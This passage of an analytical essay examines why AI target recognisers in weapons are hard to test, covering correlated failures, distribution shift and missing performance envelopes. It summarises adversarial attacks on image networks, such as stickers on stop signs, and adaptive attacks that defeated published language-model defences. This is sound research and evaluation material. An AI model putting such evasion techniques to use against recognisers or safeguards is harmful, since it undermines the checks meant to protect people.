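Nuclear planners faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they calculated how many American missile silos a Soviet attack would destroy. Davis, in *Probabilistic Dependencies in Combat Models*, calls the salvo formula "naive" for this purpose because warheads on the same missile fail together if the missile fails. His example uses 1,000 silos, 85 per cent reliability and a 65 per cent chance that a working warhead destroys its silo. Two independent warheads per silo would leave about 200 silos standing, whereas two from the same missile would leave about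 254. Analysts therefore often assumed an attacker would aim warheads from different missiles at each silo. This removes the shared failure, although dust and debris from the first explosion can still stop the second warhead.

Firing several missiles may do little to help if they all carry the same learned component. A bad weld may affect only one missile in a batch, but every copy of a model has the same parameters and therefore the same weaknesses. Given the same image, the copies normally give the same answer, right or wrong. Four drones approaching a vehicle from different angles see slightly different images, but the vehicle, weather and camouflage are the same, so the drones may still all make the same mistake.

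Copies of conventional software also share their faults, but there engineers can at least read the rules and may find the faulty one.

The effect arises if some situations are harder than others, even when no single fault defeats every copy. Let θ be the probability that one drone misses in a particular situation, and suppose the drones are independent once the situation is fixed. The chance that all n drones miss is then the average of θⁿ over situations. This is never smaller than the nth power of the average θ, which the salvo formula uses. The two are equal only if every situation is equally hard.

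For example, a recogniser might find vehicles in the open 95 per cent of the time and vehicles under nets 5 per cent of the time. If 58 per cent of vehicles are in the open, its overall hit rate is 57 per cent. Four drones sent at one vehicle will destroy it only about 66 per cent of the time, because against a netted vehicle all four usually miss. It would take 15 drones to reach 80 per cent, compared with two if the shots were independent.

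### Versions built separately

Identical copies of a model could all fail in the same way, so *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends models with different designs or training data. Each weapon could carry a different model, or one weapon could carry several that vote. The benefit depends on how independently the models fail, and researchers have been measuring this independence in ordinary software for forty years.

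In the classic 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, all using the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then it ran on a million more.

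Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some students made the same geometry mistakes, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults involved students from both universities.

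Knight and Leveson had tested only one small application, and they were careful to say that voting might still work, though less well than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They used the same specification, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entrance test. In a million trials, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs drew the wrong circle around a set of three points.

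Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and almost any two partners would outvote it. Voting removed most of the individual errors but left the shared ones, so the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the worst group's 419.

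Both experiments used the same small specification, so their agreement is limited evidence about other software. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of programs, with 12 language models writing solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have produced. That share fell below 30 per cent when one model had written all the solutions.

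These experiments tested programs made of written rules, including programs written by an AI. For errors made by learned models themselves, the best measurements come from language models answering multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another set of questions, 349 models agreed on 42 per cent of their joint errors, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even those with different designs from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

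With errors this similar, voting can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong.

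None of this evidence comes from target recognisers, and answering legal questions is very different from identifying tanks in infrared images. But the language models probably share errors because they learn from much of the same text, and target recognisers could have a similar problem. Two companies building recognisers for the same army may have to train them on the same few images of a new enemy vehicle.

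Separately trained models can also fail together because they receive the same bad input, so two recognisers behind one fogged lens are not much better than one. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents that consult the same faulty evidence. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) describes it in sensors, where one fault can cause every network that relies on the sensor to misclassify in the same way.

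A second, different model can still be worth buying. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reviews experiments with conventional software and reports that a pair of different programs fails, on average, ten to a hundred times less often than a single one. If each program failed once in a thousand demands and the failures were independent, the pair would fail a thousand times less often. A buyer can expect some benefit from a second model, but should measure it before relying on it.

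### Misses and attacks on the wrong target

If a weapon misses, the crew can make up for it by firing again, provided that the target is still there and they have ammunition left. But an attack on an ambulance cannot be undone, and each additional weapon fired increases the risk of one.

Suppose that each drone in a salvo of four has a 1 per cent chance of attacking something it should not. If the drones err independently, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 3.9 per cent. If they always err together, the chance stays at 1 per cent, but any error means four wrongful attacks. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.04 per salvo in both cases, but shared errors concentrate them in fewer salvos.

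Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) considers the extreme case, in which an autonomous weapon starts attacking the wrong targets and could continue until it runs out of ammunition. If other weapons of the same type share the fault, large numbers could attack friendly forces at once. Scharre measures the danger by how much damage a weapon could do before a person can intervene. He accepts that people make mistakes and that weapons with an operator also fail, but argues that an operator who has to approve each attack can stop after the first mistake.

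A second recogniser can reduce wrongful attacks if the weapon fires only when both agree. Suppose each one correctly identifies 90 per cent of real targets and mistakes 1 per cent of protected objects for targets. If they err independently, the pair accepts 81 per cent of real targets and only one protected object in 10,000. The extra misses matter little, since more shots can make up for them. But if the second recogniser repeats the first one's mistake half the time, the pair accepts one protected object in 200, which is only half the rate of a single recogniser. When both recognisers fail on a protected object, the weapon fires only if both mistake it for a target. If one takes an ambulance for a tank and the other takes it for a bush, both are wrong but the weapon does not fire.

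### Cheap drones in large numbers

The case for fielding cheap drones at low reliability starts from the salvo formula. If a factory can make thousands of them, an army can send several at each target, and a low hit rate merely raises the cost per target destroyed. A drone that hits one time in five needs five launches per hit on average, which may still be cheaper than one good missile.

This argument is largely right about misses, at least where shots fail independently. Cheap drones are also easy to test. An army that can afford to lose thousands in combat can fly a hundred in trials, so it has little excuse for not knowing the hit rate. Those trials need varied targets, weather and camouflage, because a hundred flights at one parked vehicle would not reveal weaknesses that all the drones share.

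The argument for accepting modest reliability is much weaker when it comes to wrongful attacks. Let h be the probability that a launch destroys its intended target and w the probability that it ends in an attack on something else. If the army launches drones one at a time until each target is destroyed, the expected number of wrongful attacks per target destroyed is w / h. With w at 1 per cent, a drone that hits 95 per cent of the time causes about 1.1 wrongful attacks for every 100 targets destroyed. At 57 per cent it causes 1.8, and at 20 per cent it causes 5. Launching four drones at once at each target raises the 57 per cent figure from 1.8 to 4.1, because some of the launches turn out to be unnecessary. A low price does not reduce these rates, and it raises the total number of wrongful attacks by encouraging more launches.

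A miss can also cause harm. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia exploded short of its target, so a simple count of hits and misses would have recorded it as a miss. An accurate estimate of w has to include warheads that explode in the wrong place, regardless of which target the recogniser selected.

Low reliability is easiest to defend where a wrongful attack is unlikely or impossible. Scharre's example is a weapon that attacks military vehicles or undersea targets in areas without civilians, with limits on where and for how long it can operate. Low reliability is also easier to defend if an operator picks the target and the software only steers the drone to it, although the software can still lose the target and lock onto something else.

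For a drone that chooses its own targets in a city, a buyer needs a separate limit on w, the probability that a launch leads to a wrongful attack. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, defends failures during testing as a normal part of engineering but says that some failures are intolerable, especially if they persist in weapons that troops are using. Even 300 launches without a wrongful attack would show only that w is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An army that then launched 10,000 of the drones could expect up to 100 wrongful attacks.

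## Why learned components have no physical performance envelope

Engineers have long been able to accept missiles and aircraft after far fewer than 300 trials because, besides counting successes, they knew a good deal from physics about how the hardware would behave in untested conditions. Testers of a learned component mostly lack this knowledge.

### Filling the gaps between tests

Suppose engineers want to know how far a missile flies. They know from physics which variables matter, such as propellant temperature, launch angle and altitude, and which don't, such as paint colour. They also know that a slightly warmer motor burns slightly faster. If the missile flies 40 km at 10 °C and 42 km at 30 °C, they can be fairly sure, without firing another one, that it will fly about 41 km at 20 °C.

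A system's performance envelope is the range of conditions within which its behaviour is known and changes smoothly. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense gives the example of an aircraft, whose envelope might consist of ranges of altitude and speed and the permitted weather. Engineers usually know where behaviour stops changing smoothly. An aircraft's performance can change abruptly near Mach 1, the speed of sound, and engineers can predict this from physics before anyone flies that fast. Experiments on people have similarly shown that conversation over a radio link gets much harder as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

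Smooth behaviour lets engineers learn a lot from a few tests. Over a limited range, they can often approximate a smooth response with a quadratic model:

y = b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢᵢxᵢ² + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here y is the result, such as the miss distance, the x's are the variables, and the b's are coefficients that engineers estimate from tests. With six variables, the equation has one constant, six linear terms, six squares and 15 products of two different variables, for a total of 28 coefficients. Testing every combination of a low, middle and high value of each variable would take 729 runs, according to NIST, the US standards institute. A standard plan uses only 45 of those combinations, which is 17 more than the minimum needed to estimate 28 coefficients, so engineers can also check how well the equation fits.

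Statisticians call this a designed experiment. The 45 tests are enough only because the engineers have already ruled out more complicated shapes. The results alone could not exclude a narrow spike between two test points, but engineers exclude it because they know of no physical process that would cause one.

### Certifying warheads without exploding them

American nuclear weapons are the extreme case of relying on physics instead of full tests. The United States last conducted an explosive test of a warhead in 1992, according to Air Force Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026), yet officials certify every year that the stockpile is safe and reliable. Since 2001 the three weapons laboratories have supported that judgement with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties.

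Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, describe how it works. Experts go through the stages of a warhead's operation and draw up a watch list of credible ways to fail, including corroded metal and cracked explosive. For each item they choose a quantity that they can measure or calculate, and they estimate the value it must reach for the warhead to work. The margin M is the distance between the expected value V and the threshold T. The uncertainty U is the sum of the possible errors in the two estimates:

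M / U = (V − T) / (U_V + U_T)

Suppose a battery must supply at least 24 volts, give or take 0.5, and engineers expect it to supply 28, give or take 1. The margin is 4 volts and the total uncertainty is 1.5, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is about 2.7. In the worst case, the battery supplies 27 volts when 24.5 are needed. A ratio above 1 means that the battery supplies more than it needs to even in this worst case. Goodwin and Juzaitis want the ratio to be well above 1 for every critical item.

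Physicists can apply the method to a warhead because they know roughly what drives each failure. A modern warhead has two stages, and the explosion of the first must be strong enough to set off the second. *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the National Academies' review of the method, shows this relationship as a cliff. The second stage works properly above a certain energy from the first, and the yield collapses below it. Designers estimate this threshold and design the first stage to exceed it by a wide margin.

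A single ratio makes the method look more exact than it is. At the time of the review, the laboratories had not agreed whether an "uncertainty" meant one standard deviation or two. If it means one standard deviation, and the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 16 per cent chance that the true threshold is higher than the assumed worst case. The reviewers also found that the simulation codes left out some physical effects and treated others crudely. Nobody had a rigorous way to determine how close a new problem was to past experiments, so experts had to judge. The reviewers still called the method sound and valuable.

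They also warned against confusing a one-in-ten dud rate caused by loose manufacturing with a one-in-ten chance that physicists have misjudged some material, in which case no device works. As with salvos, using a second device helps only with the manufacturing problem.

The laboratories also had data from the roughly 1,000 nuclear tests that the United States carried out before it stopped testing, although, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, only a few of those tests were designed to measure the uncertainties in a particular part of the explosive package. Even with this record, Goodwin and Juzaitis expected a major "surprise" in the stockpile every few years, and they recommended independent red teams to look for failures that the designers had not thought of.

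In October 2025 President Trump ordered new tests of nuclear weapons. The following March, while officials were still working out how to carry out the order, Adm. Richard Correll, Trump's nominee to command US nuclear forces, told senators that there was no need to test warheads. *Rosen Pushes Energy Secretary to Admit Explosive Nuclear Testing is Not Needed* (Office of Senator Rosen, 2026) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying in May that the laboratory leaders and the commander of those forces had again certified the stockpile as reliable, based on non-explosive testing. Nobody can check that certification directly without an explosion, so these officials are expressing confidence in the physics, the old test records and the people who interpret them.

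### Failures inside the tested region

The Department of Defense says in section 2.2.1 of the guidebook that its testers can't reason about machine learning in this way, because small changes in the input of many learned models can cause sudden, large changes in the output. Failures may then be scattered across the range of conditions, including between conditions in which the model worked. The department adds that in most cases no theory predicts where the equivalents of Mach 1 and 200 milliseconds will be.

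According to the Department of Defense guidebook *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, comprehensive testing of a system with a very large number of possible states is feasible only if testers can describe its performance envelope. They need that description to interpolate between test points or extrapolate beyond them. Machine learning lacks an underlying theory, which makes the envelope difficult to describe.

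Testers often do not even know which variables to vary. Paint colour has no effect on a rocket motor, but it may greatly affect a recogniser's output, as may a shadow, a wet road or the trees behind the target.

Designed experiments can therefore make a learned component look more predictable than it is. Suppose testers photograph a tank under 45 combinations of range, viewing angle, sun angle, humidity, background brightness and camera tilt. The recogniser scores each image between 0 and 1 for how strongly it resembles a tank, and all 45 scores lie between 0.90 and 0.96. The testers fit a quadratic to the scores, find that its typical error is 0.02, and predict a score of 0.93, give or take about 0.05, for an untested combination.

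That 0.05 is calculated from the scatter at the 45 tested points, assuming that the scores between them follow the same smooth surface. If the score drops to 0.1 at a viewing angle halfway between two tested ones, none of the 45 results will show the drop, and the calculated error will still be 0.05. The department warns in the guidebook that such experiments tend to overestimate predictability and miss the worst behaviour. It suggests using them to measure average performance and having red teams look for failures between the test points.

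Repeating a test doesn't help much either. Engineers normally repeat a trial at the same settings to see how much the results vary by chance. A fixed recogniser run twice on the same stored image usually gives the same answer, so the repeat shows no variation. Outdoors, the light and camera noise change from moment to moment, so testers may be unable to recreate the exact image that caused a failure.

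### How far one test result reaches

The difference between a missile and a recogniser can be put in a single inequality. If a system's output never changes faster than some rate L, a test result also limits the output in nearby conditions:

|f(x) − f(xᵢ)| ≤ L × d(x, xᵢ)

Here x is an untested condition, xᵢ is the nearest tested one, f is the output, d is the distance between the two conditions, and L is the Lipschitz constant. Suppose physics limits the change in a missile's miss distance to 0.2 metres per kilometre of range, and engineers fire at targets 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 km away. Every range from 10 to 60 km is then within 5 km of a tested range, so the miss distance there is within one metre of a measured value.

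Even for hardware, the number of tests this bound requires grows quickly with the number of variables. Testing every combination of five values for each of six variables takes 15,625 tests. Engineers can use just 45 because they assume a quadratic shape as well as a limited slope.

For a recogniser, every pixel is a variable, so a small grey image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 variables. Testing every combination of five values per pixel would require a number of tests that is 2,863 digits long. Even a quadratic model in these variables would have 8.4 million coefficients.

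A tester could reasonably object that almost all of those images are meaningless static, and that a real camera sees only a tiny fraction of them. It would make more sense to describe the scene with a few variables such as range and sun angle, as in the experiment with 45 photographs. This makes the number of tests manageable, but the testers need a value of L for those variables and have no physical law from which to calculate it. They could estimate L from the differences between their test results, but the estimate would miss any steep change between two tested points.

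### Pandas, turtles and stop signs

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found evidence that L can be enormous for image recognisers. They made a neural network mislabel images by changing them so slightly that people saw no difference. The altered images, called adversarial examples, often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different pictures.

In the best-known case, published in 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues started with a photograph that a network labelled a panda with a score of 57.7 per cent. They changed each pixel by roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The network then labelled the picture a gibbon with a score of 99.3 per cent.

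The panda score therefore fell by about 0.57 even though no pixel changed by more than about one step. If distance means the largest change to any pixel, L is at least 0.57 per step for this network. Two different 8-bit images must differ by at least one step in some pixel, so even for the closest possible untested image, the inequality allows an error of 0.57 on a score that ranges from 0 to 1. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for any image that testers have not run.

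This calculation describes the worst case. Goodfellow's group calculated which way to change each pixel, whereas random noise of the same size seldom changes a network's answer. Adversarial examples therefore show that a network's output can change sharply very close to ordinary images, where nobody inspecting the image would suspect it, but not that recognisers usually fail after tiny changes.

Later experiments produced the effect with physical objects. In 2017 a group at MIT 3D-printed a toy turtle that a network classified as a rifle from most viewing angles. The next year, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, which made a network misclassify it in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. An army could easily put stickers on its vehicles.

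Defences have a poor record. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences newly presented at a leading conference, and broke six completely and a seventh in part. Adversarial training, in which developers include altered images in the training data, has lasted best. In 2017 Aleksander Madry's group at MIT reported testing an adversarially trained network on a standard set of small colour photographs. It classified 87 per cent correctly when the images were unaltered and 46 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel by up to eight steps.

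By 2024 a team led by Brian Bartoldson at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had raised accuracy under this kind of attack to about 74 per cent. Without an attack, networks scored close to 100 per cent on the same photographs. The team calculated that larger models and more data would improve accuracy slowly, with gains levelling off near 90 per cent. People seemed to reach about the same limit, because some of the altered images no longer matched their labels.

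In February 2025 Javier Rando, Carlini and two colleagues wrote that progress had been slow even on toy problems such as small changes to images, and that work on language models was even harder to evaluate. That October, Carlini and another group tested 12 recent defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero. Language models are very different from target recognisers, but, as in 2018, tests with weak attacks had made the defences look much better than they were.

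### The chance of missing a bad region

A small random test can easily miss failures that occur in ordinary situations, where no adversary is choosing how to alter each pixel. If a component fails in 1 per cent of the situations in its operational profile and testers draw 20 situations at random, the chance that they see no failures is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent.

| Share of situations in which the component fails | Chance of missing them all in 20 tests | In 100 tests | In 300 tests |
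|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | less than 0.01% | practically zero |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

The same arithmetic applies to hardware. If an aircraft spends 1 per cent of its flying time close to Mach 1, a sample of 20 random moments will also miss that speed range 82 per cent of the time. But engineers know in advance that trouble is likely near Mach 1, so they don't rely on random sampling. They have a pilot fly at that speed, and one flight covers what might otherwise have taken hundreds of random samples.

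Testers of a recogniser can and should also target difficult conditions, such as fog, low sun and camouflage nets. But these choices reflect what people find hard to see, and a recogniser can fail on an image that people find easy, as it did with the panda.

Finding one failure may also reveal little about the rest. If the 1 per cent is a single block, such as all vehicles under nets, a tester who hits it once has probably found the whole problem. But it could also be a thousand small pockets with no obvious connection. The Department of Defense notes that such regions are also hard to describe concisely to operators and decision-makers. A pilot can follow an instruction to stay below Mach 0.95, but no crew could follow a list of a thousand combinations of sun angle, background and camera tilt.

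### Parnas against missile-defence software

Engineers argued about software and test points decades before learned components reached weapons. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to develop one. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, joined its panel on computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

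Parnas begins his main argument with traditional engineers, who describe bridges, engines and radio circuits with continuous functions. He wrote that a system described this way "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in the input always cause small changes in the output. Engineers also build devices that switch between separate states, and they can test every state if there are only a few. A computer chip has an enormous number of states, but it consists mostly of many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit fully.

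Software offers neither advantage. It has a vast number of states, little repetition, and no continuity to connect one test result with the next. According to Parnas, programmers cope by trial and error and release a program when the rate of new errors has dropped to a level management accepts. Military aircraft software became dependable because crews used it in near-battle conditions and programmers fixed what went wrong. In Vietnam, some programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

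Nobody could have tested a missile shield under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, and that war would be over too quickly for anyone to fix the software. The designers would not know what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. Parnas concluded that nobody would ever be confident that the software worked.

Other advisers disagreed and thought that industry could develop the software within several years, although they too regarded it as the hardest part of the project. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a note in the files of the Stanford AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. This is true, but it doesn't refute Parnas's more practical argument that a proof of correctness requires a specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy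 one for an attack whose details were unknown. The argument was never settled in practice because the United States never built the shield that Reagan described.

Parnas also distrusted the AI of his day, in which programmers questioned human experts and turned their rules of thumb into code. When such a program failed on a case, the programmers added another rule, until nobody understood the result. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. Machine learning works differently, but retraining a model after each new failure has a similar drawback, because developers correct the known cases without learning much about the others.

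Two of the problems are worse for a learned component than for the programs Parnas criticised. One is the difficulty of writing a specification. An engineer can write down what an autopilot should do when an aircraft flies too low, but nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a tank, which is part of the reason for using machine learning. Developers use labelled examples instead, and these define the right answer only for the images they include. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aviation, rail and car engineers, lists this lack of a specification among the main obstacles to certification.

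The other problem is that nobody can read a learned component's logic. When a conventional program fails, a programmer can often find the wrong line by looking at the place where it failed, even if the whole program is too large for one person to understand. Delseny and colleagues write that data determine a learned component's behaviour, rather than instructions as in a conventional program. When a learned component gives a wrong answer, an engineer who inspects it finds millions of numbers, all of which may have contributed a little.

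Neural networks don't fit Parnas's account in one respect. Most of them are continuous functions, at least until the last step, in which the software turns the scores into a label, so by his test they should contain no hidden surprises. But continuity only guarantees that the output changes little if the input changes little enough, and for the panda image that meant by less than one step of brightness. Traditional engineers were protected because the output of their systems changed gradually, at a known rate, whereas a network's output can change extremely fast even when the network is continuous.

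### Cliffs in hardware

A defender of machine learning could reply that this comparison makes hardware look more predictable than it is. A warhead's yield can collapse below a threshold, wings stall, and cold can stiffen a rubber seal until it leaks. Missiles also fail for reasons that no theory predicted. The faulty battery in GMD's interceptors went unnoticed through several flights. The weapons laboratories had to expect a surprise every few years, so a few dozen tests were not enough to know the hardware.

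The performance envelope of a physical system is partly an assumption. If engineers leave out a variable that matters, their tests will mislead them in much the same way as the 45 photographs of a tank. This also weakens any claim that GMD's 20 tests would be enough if the system contained no AI.

Engineers can still do much more about abrupt failures in physical components than in learned ones. Most abrupt physical failures have a cause that engineers can identify, measure and avoid by a margin, and they can apply that knowledge to the next design. Once they know that a seal stiffens in the cold, they can calculate a safe temperature for every missile that uses the same rubber. When developers find an image that a recogniser misclassifies, they can add it to the training data, but they can't use it to calculate where the next failure will be. The retrained model may also fail on images that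 the old one classified correctly.

Much of a weapon with a learned component is still ordinary hardware and has a physical performance envelope. Adding a neural network to a missile doesn't change how its motor, fins and fuse behave. Engineers can use physics for those parts and save their scarce live shots for what physics doesn't cover, including how the recogniser behaves in flight.

### Averages and small networks

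Testers can estimate a component's average performance without a performance envelope if they draw independent situations at random from the operational profile. For example, if a recogniser gets 285 of 300 such situations right, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its reliability is about 92 to 97 per cent. This interval is valid even if the recogniser's performance varies sharply from one situation to the next.

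This answer is enough for many weapons, including cheap drones. But it requires hundreds of independent test situations, whereas an envelope lets testers of hardware use only a few dozen. The estimate also becomes invalid if the enemy learns which situations to create, and it doesn't measure how serious the 15 errors were. The Department of Defense notes that a model's worst errors sometimes occur in very rare conditions, where the risk is tolerable, and sometimes at moments critical to the mission.

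Developers can also trade some average performance for fewer extreme errors by changing what they reward in training. Going further, they can build a network whose slope has a known limit. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer can magnify a change by at most some factor, so the product of these factors is an upper limit for the whole:

L ≤ s₁ × s₂ × … × s_k

Here s₁ to s_k are the largest magnifications in the k layers. If each of 20 layers can triple a change, the limit is about 3.5 billion. The true L may be far lower, but a limit that high is useless. If the developers keep every magnification at 1 or below during training, L cannot exceed 1.

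If L is known, we can calculate a ratio of margin to uncertainty similar to the one used for warheads. The margin, m, is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the input changes by a distance r, each score can change by at most Lr, so the gap can shrink by at most 2Lr, which is the uncertainty. The label can't change as long as m / (2Lr) is greater than 1.

The guarantee holds, but for images it tends to cover only small changes. If m is 0.4 and L is 1, the label is guaranteed not to change for any r below 0.2, where r is the straight-line distance between two images with brightness running from 0 to 1. In a 64-by-64 image, an r of 0.2 allows every pixel to change at once by only about 0.003, which is less than one step of brightness. A camouflage net, fog or a turn of the vehicle changes the image much more.

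Bounds are much more useful for a small network with a few physical inputs. Suppose a network sets a missile's fins from six readings such as speed, height and angle. Each reading has a meaning and a known range, and engineers can sometimes use formal verification (mathematical proof about software) to cover the whole range. Such a network can have something close to a performance envelope, but only for the fin angles it sets in response to the readings, not for the resulting flight.

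Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia, another of the nuclear weapons laboratories, therefore suggest in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023) that testers should sometimes argue for a simpler model that is easier to assess, provided that it still performs the task well enough. Simpler models often don't do so for image recognition. In the comparison by Delseny and colleagues, linear models have good mathematical properties and are easy to interpret but perform poorly on complex problems, while neural networks do well on high-dimensional data such as images. An armed force can therefore often insist on a simple, bounded model for steering a missile, but if it also wants the missile to recognise its target, it will probably have to accept a network for which no useful bound exists.

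## When conditions of use differ from conditions of test

If testers draw 300 independent situations at random, they can put a valid bound on a recogniser's average reliability without knowing its performance envelope. The bound applies only to the mix of situations they drew from. If troops later use the weapon in a different mix, the recogniser's average reliability may fall outside the bound. Engineers call this a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it encounters in use.

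### A test range with better weather than the war

Suppose a recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time in clear air and 50 per cent of the time in haze. Testers try it at a desert range where the air is clear in nine tests out of ten. On average they will measure

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905

The army then fights in a place where only four engagements in ten take place in clear air, and the reliability there is

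0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.68

The testers could not tell from their statistics that conditions of use differ from those at the test range. With 905 successes in 1,000 independent tests, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 88.5 to 92 per cent. Ten thousand tests at the same range would narrow it to about 90 to 91 per cent, but it would still apply only to the conditions tested there.

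Testers who recorded the weather in each test can correct the figure by reweighting their results. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) gives the example of a classifier that correctly identifies 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester whose images are nine-tenths cats measures 94 per cent accuracy, and one whose images are nine-tenths dogs measures 86 per cent. Wiesbrock puts the real ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about three to four. Either tester can reweight the results to that ratio and get 90.7 per cent.

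Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because only about 100 of the 1,000 desert tests were in haze and those 100 now carry most of the weight. The corrected estimate is 68 per cent, with an interval of roughly 62 to 74 per cent, about as wide as the testers would have got from 240 tests in the wartime mix. With 20 live shots, only two would be in haze. Both would have a one-in-four chance of succeeding together, and reweighting would then give an estimate of about 98 per cent.

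The correction also assumes that haze at the test range affects the recogniser in the same way as haze in war. Testers may log both thin morning mist and thick smoke as "haze", though the two may affect the recogniser very differently. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the conditions into narrower classes until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each class. He concedes that testers with realistic resources can hardly do this systematically, but argues that a rough model of the conditions is better than none.

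### How far a mismatch can raise the failure rate

Testers often don't know the failure rate in each condition, only the overall rate. They can still limit the damage from a mismatch if they know how common each condition is in the tests and in use. Let fᵢ be the failure rate in condition i, tᵢ the share of tests in that condition, and uᵢ its share of use. Then

F_use = Σ uᵢfᵢ = Σ (uᵢ/tᵢ) × tᵢfᵢ ≤ w × Σ tᵢfᵢ = w × F_test

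where w is the largest of the ratios uᵢ/tᵢ. In words, the failure rate in use is at most w times the failure rate in the tests, and w is the largest factor by which any condition is more common in use.

In the desert example, haze makes up 60 per cent of use but 10 per cent of the tests, so w is 6. The failure rate measured in the tests was 9.5 per cent, so the rate in use could be as high as six times that, or 57 per cent. The true rate in use is 32 per cent, which is below the bound because some of the test failures happened in clear air. If they had all happened in haze, the rate in use would have been 57 per cent.

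When tests are few, even a small w substantially lowers the reliability they can support. Twenty-two hits without a miss show, at 90 per cent confidence, that a missile fails at most 10 per cent of the time under test conditions. If w is 2, meaning that no condition is more than twice as common in war as in the tests, the same 22 hits support a reliability of only 80 per cent. They support only 40 per cent if w is 6, and no reliability above zero if w is 10 or more.

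*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) works out this kind of bound for the software that shuts down nuclear reactors. In its example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of emergency, so its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Only six of the tests belong to the rarest class. If that class makes up 10.2 per cent of real emergencies instead of 0.2 per cent, w is 51 and the simple bound rises to 5.1 per cent. An exact calculation gives 4.0 per cent, and this figure depends almost entirely on the six tests from the rarest class.

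This problem is easy to fix if testers think of it in time. Another 300 tests of the rare class would lower the worst case to 0.22 per cent, and 300 more of every class would restore the original bound. Missile testers can't add 300 shots, but they can move some of their shots from common conditions to rare ones that might become common.

No amount of arithmetic helps with a condition that nobody tested. If the army fights in snow and none of the tests took place in snow, calculating w means dividing by zero, so the bound is undefined. Testers can only say that the missile can't fail in snow more often than it is used in snow:

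F_use ≤ u_snow + w′ × F_test

Here w′ is the largest ratio among the tested conditions. If snow makes up 2 per cent of use, leaving it untested adds at most two percentage points to the possible failure rate, which a buyer of cheap drones may accept. But if an army allows wrongful attacks in only one in 100,000 engagements, an untested condition that makes up 1 per cent of use could by itself produce a thousand times that rate.

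### Ninety per cent confident and 25 per cent right

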